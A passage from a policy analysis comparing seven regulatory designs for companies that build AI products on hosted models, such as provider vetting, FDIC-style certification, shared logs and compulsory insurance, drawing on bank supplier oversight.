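Strict checks could therefore increase the number of faulty products if they push enough companies away. Suppose 1,000 companies each run one product on a hosted model, and 5 percent of the products have a serious fault. New checks halve this rate among the companies that stay. The others switch to downloaded models, which no provider monitors, and 10 percent of their products have a serious fault. If 20 percent of companies leave, the number of faulty products falls from 50 to 40. If 40 percent leave, it rises to 55. With these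 numbers, the checks do more harm than good once more than a third of companies leave.

Nobody knows the real figures. A company that needs the most capable model has less choice, and some wrapper companies lack the skill and money to run a downloaded model. But the example suggests that quick, cheap checks may prevent more harm than thorough ones that take months, and that if providers have duties, companies that run downloaded models need some too.

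### Seven possible designs

A law does not have to copy the sponsor bank's role in full. The table shows how seven designs would divide the four duties.

| Design | Prevent | Monitor | Report | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider as gatekeeper | Provider vets customers | Provider | Provider, to a regulator | Nobody new |
| Duties by role | Each company, for its own part | Mainly the deployer | Depends on the law | Nobody new |
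| Rules for companies that build on models | Wrapper company | Wrapper company | Wrapper company, to a regulator | Nobody new |
| Registration or examination of suppliers | Supplier | Regulator | Supplier, to the regulator | Nobody new |
| Certification | Supplier meets a standard; customer stays responsible | Certifier and customer | Supplier, to the certifier | Nobody new |
| Shared logs and exit plans | Wrapper company plans for failure | Provider and wrapper company | Each company, to the other | Nobody new, though victims get better evidence |
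| Compulsory insurance or reserves | Insurer, through its prices and conditions | Insurer, in part | Insured company, to its insurer | Insurer or reserve |

Only the last design finds money for the person harmed. The others would need a separate liability rule.

### The provider as gatekeeper

A gatekeeper rule would extend to ordinary wrapper companies the kind of vetting that OpenAI already requires of businesses reselling access to its models.

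The least demanding version of such a duty would be to keep a list of customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2023 banking guidance expects a bank to keep an inventory of all its outside relationships, while the proposed replacement would let banks leave out low-risk ones such as office services. A model provider could ask each commercial customer what its product does, whether children will use it and whom to call in an emergency. Customers could lie, but the provider could use the list to decide which products to test, as PIRG tested Kumma.

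A stricter version would require the provider to approve each product before launch. But providers sell chatbots and writing tools of their own, so a wrapper company might have to show its plans to a competitor that could delay or reject the product. A law could limit this danger by making providers publish their criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and allow appeals to somebody outside the provider. These safeguards would cost money, and small companies would still have trouble proving that a refusal was unfair.

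Banks want regulators to confirm that a bank only has to oversee companies it has a contract with. Under the Consumer Bankers Association's proposal, a bank would check how well its supplier manages its own suppliers but would not vet those companies itself. The association adds that banks sometimes face legal obstacles even to asking for contracts further down the supply chain. Under a similar rule, the model provider behind the clinic's assistant would have to check how the wrapper company chooses and supervises its customers, but would not have to inspect the clinic.

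Checking end users would be much more intrusive. A bank has to know who its customers are, and a provider with the same duty might demand identity documents from all 50,000 users of the homework app to find out which are children. The app already has their dates of birth, so it could tell the provider that a user is under 18 and label her messages with a code instead of her name. That would give the provider most of what it needs for safety.

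Liability could also make providers block too much. A provider that is liable for harmful answers but not for refusing reasonable questions is safer refusing. Teenagers with questions about contraception and nurses with questions about overdoses would then have a harder time getting answers. A regulator could counter this by measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and by judging the provider on its overall system instead of on each mistake.

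### Duties by role

In June 2026, BSA proposed fitting each company's duties to its role as a developer, integrator or deployer. Integrators come between the other two and put a model into an application for others to use. An integrator knows what it changed, but usually cannot directly see how the developer trained the model or how the deployer uses the product. BSA argues that dividing duties by role spares companies from obligations they cannot carry out and protects customers better.

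This would cost less than making providers vet every product, and it avoids most of the surveillance problem. It is weakest where a risk comes from combining several companies' work. The developer can say that its model was safe in testing, the integrator that it only added instructions, and the deployer that it bought a finished product. Someone needs to be responsible for testing the combined product, and the integrator is the obvious choice because it puts the parts together.

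BSA's approach also largely accepts the current division of knowledge. A provider that keeps no list of its customers' products will know little about them and, under a simple reading of BSA's principle, would owe little. The guidance from Barrett and colleagues avoids this by counting knowledge and abilities that a company has the opportunity to acquire. With that change, role-based duties could require a provider to ask basic questions about its customers' products, while leaving the detailed work to the customers.

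### Rules for the companies that build on models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers directly regulating companies that build on foundation models. It focuses mainly on those that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model, which can make it more capable or weaken its safeguards. Rules for the original developer may then have little effect, because the modified model is no longer the one the developer tested.

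But these companies are numerous and varied, and new ones keep appearing. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung worry that direct rules would be hard to enforce and could hold back innovation. They expect regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

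The argument fits fine-tuning better than it fits the toy bear, since a wrapper company can make a dangerous product without changing the model. Regulating such products by use may make more sense. Norhashim reports support in Singapore for rules that target particular sectors according to their risks, instead of one set of rules for all AI. A toy regulator could require every talking toy to pass a conversation test before sale, whether its maker rented the model or downloaded it. This is the simplest way to reach companies that have no provider watching them. But each sector's regulator would have to learn how to test language models, and products that fit no sector, such as companion chatbots, might escape regulation.

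### Registering and examining suppliers

A regulator could instead deal with the supplier directly. American insurance regulators have considered whether companies that supply insurers with data and models should have to register with the regulator. An insurer may be unable to explain a price because its supplier treats the model as a trade secret, and registration would give the regulator a way to ask the supplier for the explanation.

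Bank regulators already have part of this power under the Bank Service Company Act. The Consumer Bankers Association wants them to study how to use it more systematically. The association also suggests that banks report suppliers that refuse to provide necessary information, so that regulators can see patterns and decide which suppliers to examine first. It thinks a clear warning could change suppliers' behaviour even if regulators rarely acted on it.

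The association does not recommend relying on the act immediately, because regulators have too few examiners, it is unclear which companies the law covers, and large technology companies are hard to supervise under a system designed around banks. But it also argues that more than 4,000 banking organisations struggle with the same suppliers every day, with far less bargaining power than the regulators have.

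In September 2026, regulators were already paying more attention to core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they want closer supervision because these companies sometimes tell banks little about their work and can disrupt banks' checks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further by letting European authorities directly oversee critical technology suppliers to finance, though some participants in the association's roundtable found its rules on subcontractors too prescriptive.

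Examination can turn into box-ticking, which the Consumer Bankers Association blames on examiners' incentives. Examiners face almost no consequences for demanding too much paperwork, but may damage their careers if they miss a serious risk. More training will not change these incentives. The association wants agencies to reward examiners who correctly decide that a low-risk supplier needs little review. For AI, an examiner could ask a provider for evidence that it found and corrected a real fault, instead of a policy describing how it would do so.

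This design covers only suppliers to industries that already have a regulator. A regulator might question a model provider about a bank's customer-service assistant but not about the same model in a teddy bear.

### The FDIC's certification plan

The most detailed proposal comes from banking. In August 2026, the FDIC's plan for a body to certify banks' suppliers became public. Under a draft term sheet dated 21 July, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a new public-private organisation would write standards, and independent assessors would check suppliers against them. A certification programme would then decide whether to issue a certificate, and a public registry would list certified suppliers and products.

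Certification is mainly meant to stop hundreds of banks asking the same supplier the same questions. An assessor would examine the supplier once, keep the results current and let many banks use them. A certificate would be a "green light to consider" a supplier, which could help a small bank without technical specialists. Each bank would still decide whether the product suited it, negotiate the contract and monitor the supplier's work.

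The plan could cover AI, because the term sheet lists models among the things the programme might certify. A bank choosing a customer-service assistant could then see evidence that a small bank would struggle to get from a model provider on its own.

The certificate would give banks only limited legal protection. Examiners would accept it as evidence that the bank had properly vetted a supplier before taking it on, and agencies would not punish the bank for that decision. The certificate would not protect a bank that then managed the supplier badly. Consumer Finance Monitor says the lack of a full safe harbour could make certification less valuable to banks. Yet a full safe harbour would have worked badly in a case like Synapse's, because it would have let a bank stop checking the supplier for problems once it was certified.

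Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) suggests that regulators might see certification as protection against another failure like Synapse's. An assessor could have examined Synapse's whole ledger, while each of the four partner banks could examine only its own part. But the assessor would have found the shortage only if the standard required it to compare the ledger with the money at every bank. If it had merely confirmed that Synapse had a written reconciliation policy, Synapse might have passed.

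Mittal (2026) argues in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* that the plan is valuable but cannot account for risks that arise when two particular companies work together. This criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because a model's certificate would not cover the instructions and documents that a wrapper company adds.

AI products also change quickly. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that developers update models continuously and that a model may behave differently in different settings. If a provider released a new version every two months and renewed its certificate once a year, the certificate could describe a model several versions old. The FDIC's draft allows for continuous monitoring but does not specify which changes would require a new assessment.

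The draft also leaves open how the organisation would be governed and who would pay for it. If suppliers pay the assessors, an assessor that is too strict may lose business to a more lenient one. It calls for independence and controls on conflicts of interest, which would matter most when one large provider accounted for much of an assessor's income.

The certification programme would be voluntary, and examiners would not count a supplier's lack of a certificate against a bank. Clark Hill asks whether certification could become a requirement in practice anyway. That seems plausible, because a bank would have much less paperwork with a certified supplier than with an uncertified startup. Larger suppliers could spread the cost of an assessment over many customers, so the programme might make it harder for new companies to compete.

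The most useful idea for AI is a less prominent one, that suppliers might have to report serious incidents to the certification programme. If similar problems appeared at several banks, the organisation could investigate whether the supplier, the product, the assessor, the standard or the banks' own use had caused them, and then warn other banks. In rare cases of substantial harm or an imminent threat to a bank, federal regulators could also suspend a certificate immediately. AI contracts mostly lack a channel for reporting incidents in this way, so a similar body could help wrapper companies pool their complaints.

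The plan may still change. Clark Hill reported in August that the FDIC was working with seven trade groups and would probably provide the initial money, but that it was unclear whether the Federal Reserve would join. Separately, an industry coalition published 54 standards for partnerships between banks and finance apps in March 2025, according to the American Fintech Council (2025). The Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, a voluntary standards body, launched in November 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*). The American Fintech Council, one of the groups working with the FDIC, is a founding member, according to Targeted News Service. The new council may be the FDIC's plan under another name or a separate project.

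### Shared logs and exit plans

Some improvements would not require anyone to approve products. The FDIC's unfinished rule on customer records would have given a bank continuous access to records kept by another company. A similar rule for AI would let a wrapper company and its provider each preserve evidence when something goes wrong.

In the homework app, the father's complaint could trigger a temporary hold. The app would send the provider the code attached to his daughter's messages, and both companies would keep those conversations while they investigated. The provider would not need her name, and the other 49,999 users' messages would expire as usual. The hold would protect privacy better than keeping everyone's messages for a year. It would work only if the app used the codes and the complaint arrived before the provider deleted the logs. Customers with zero data retention would have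 to keep their own copies.

Exit plans address the harm a sudden cut-off can cause. A provider that closes a wrapper company's account can leave the clinic's patients without answers, much as Evolve's freeze left customers without their money. The Consumer Bankers Association wants regulators to judge banks partly on their "circuit breakers", meaning their ability to notice a failing service, isolate it and switch to another supplier or to manual work.

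For a clinic, manual work might mean a nurse answering the telephone. Switching to a second model takes more preparation. Instructions that make one model cautious may not work on another, so the wrapper company would have to test both. That much preparation is reasonable for a product people depend on for health advice, but excessive for a tool that suggests recipes.

### Compulsory insurance or reserves

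A government could require wrapper companies with risky products to carry liability insurance. Of the seven designs, this one deals most directly with a company that is too poor to pay.

Participants in the Singapore roundtable had two doubts about insurance. According to Norhashim, it works best when there is enough information about the risks, and many of AI's risks are still unknown. Insurance might also make companies less careful. These doubts are connected, because an insurer that cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one will charge the same price for both. Shared incident reports could help insurers tell them apart.

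Providers could help enforce the requirement by asking for proof of insurance before opening a commercial account for a risky use, much as a mortgage lender asks for proof of home insurance. Checking a certificate instead of reviewing the product would take far less work and give the provider little excuse to refuse a competitor. A company that downloads a model would avoid the check, though a shop or app store could ask for the same proof.

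The cost would fall hardest on small sellers. Suppose a toymaker has to pay $5,000 a year for cover. That adds $2.50 to the cost of each bear if it sells 2,000 a year, but $100, more than Kumma's price, if it sells 50. A government could exempt low-risk products or let small companies buy cover as a group, but a toy for young children is a poor candidate for an exemption.

The alternative to insurance is a reserve, money that a company sets aside to pay claims. No insurer has to price the risk, but a reserve ties up cash that a startup may need, and the company may fill it with other people's money, as Lineage says Synapse did. Anyone who relies on a reserve has to check where the money came from as well as how much is there.
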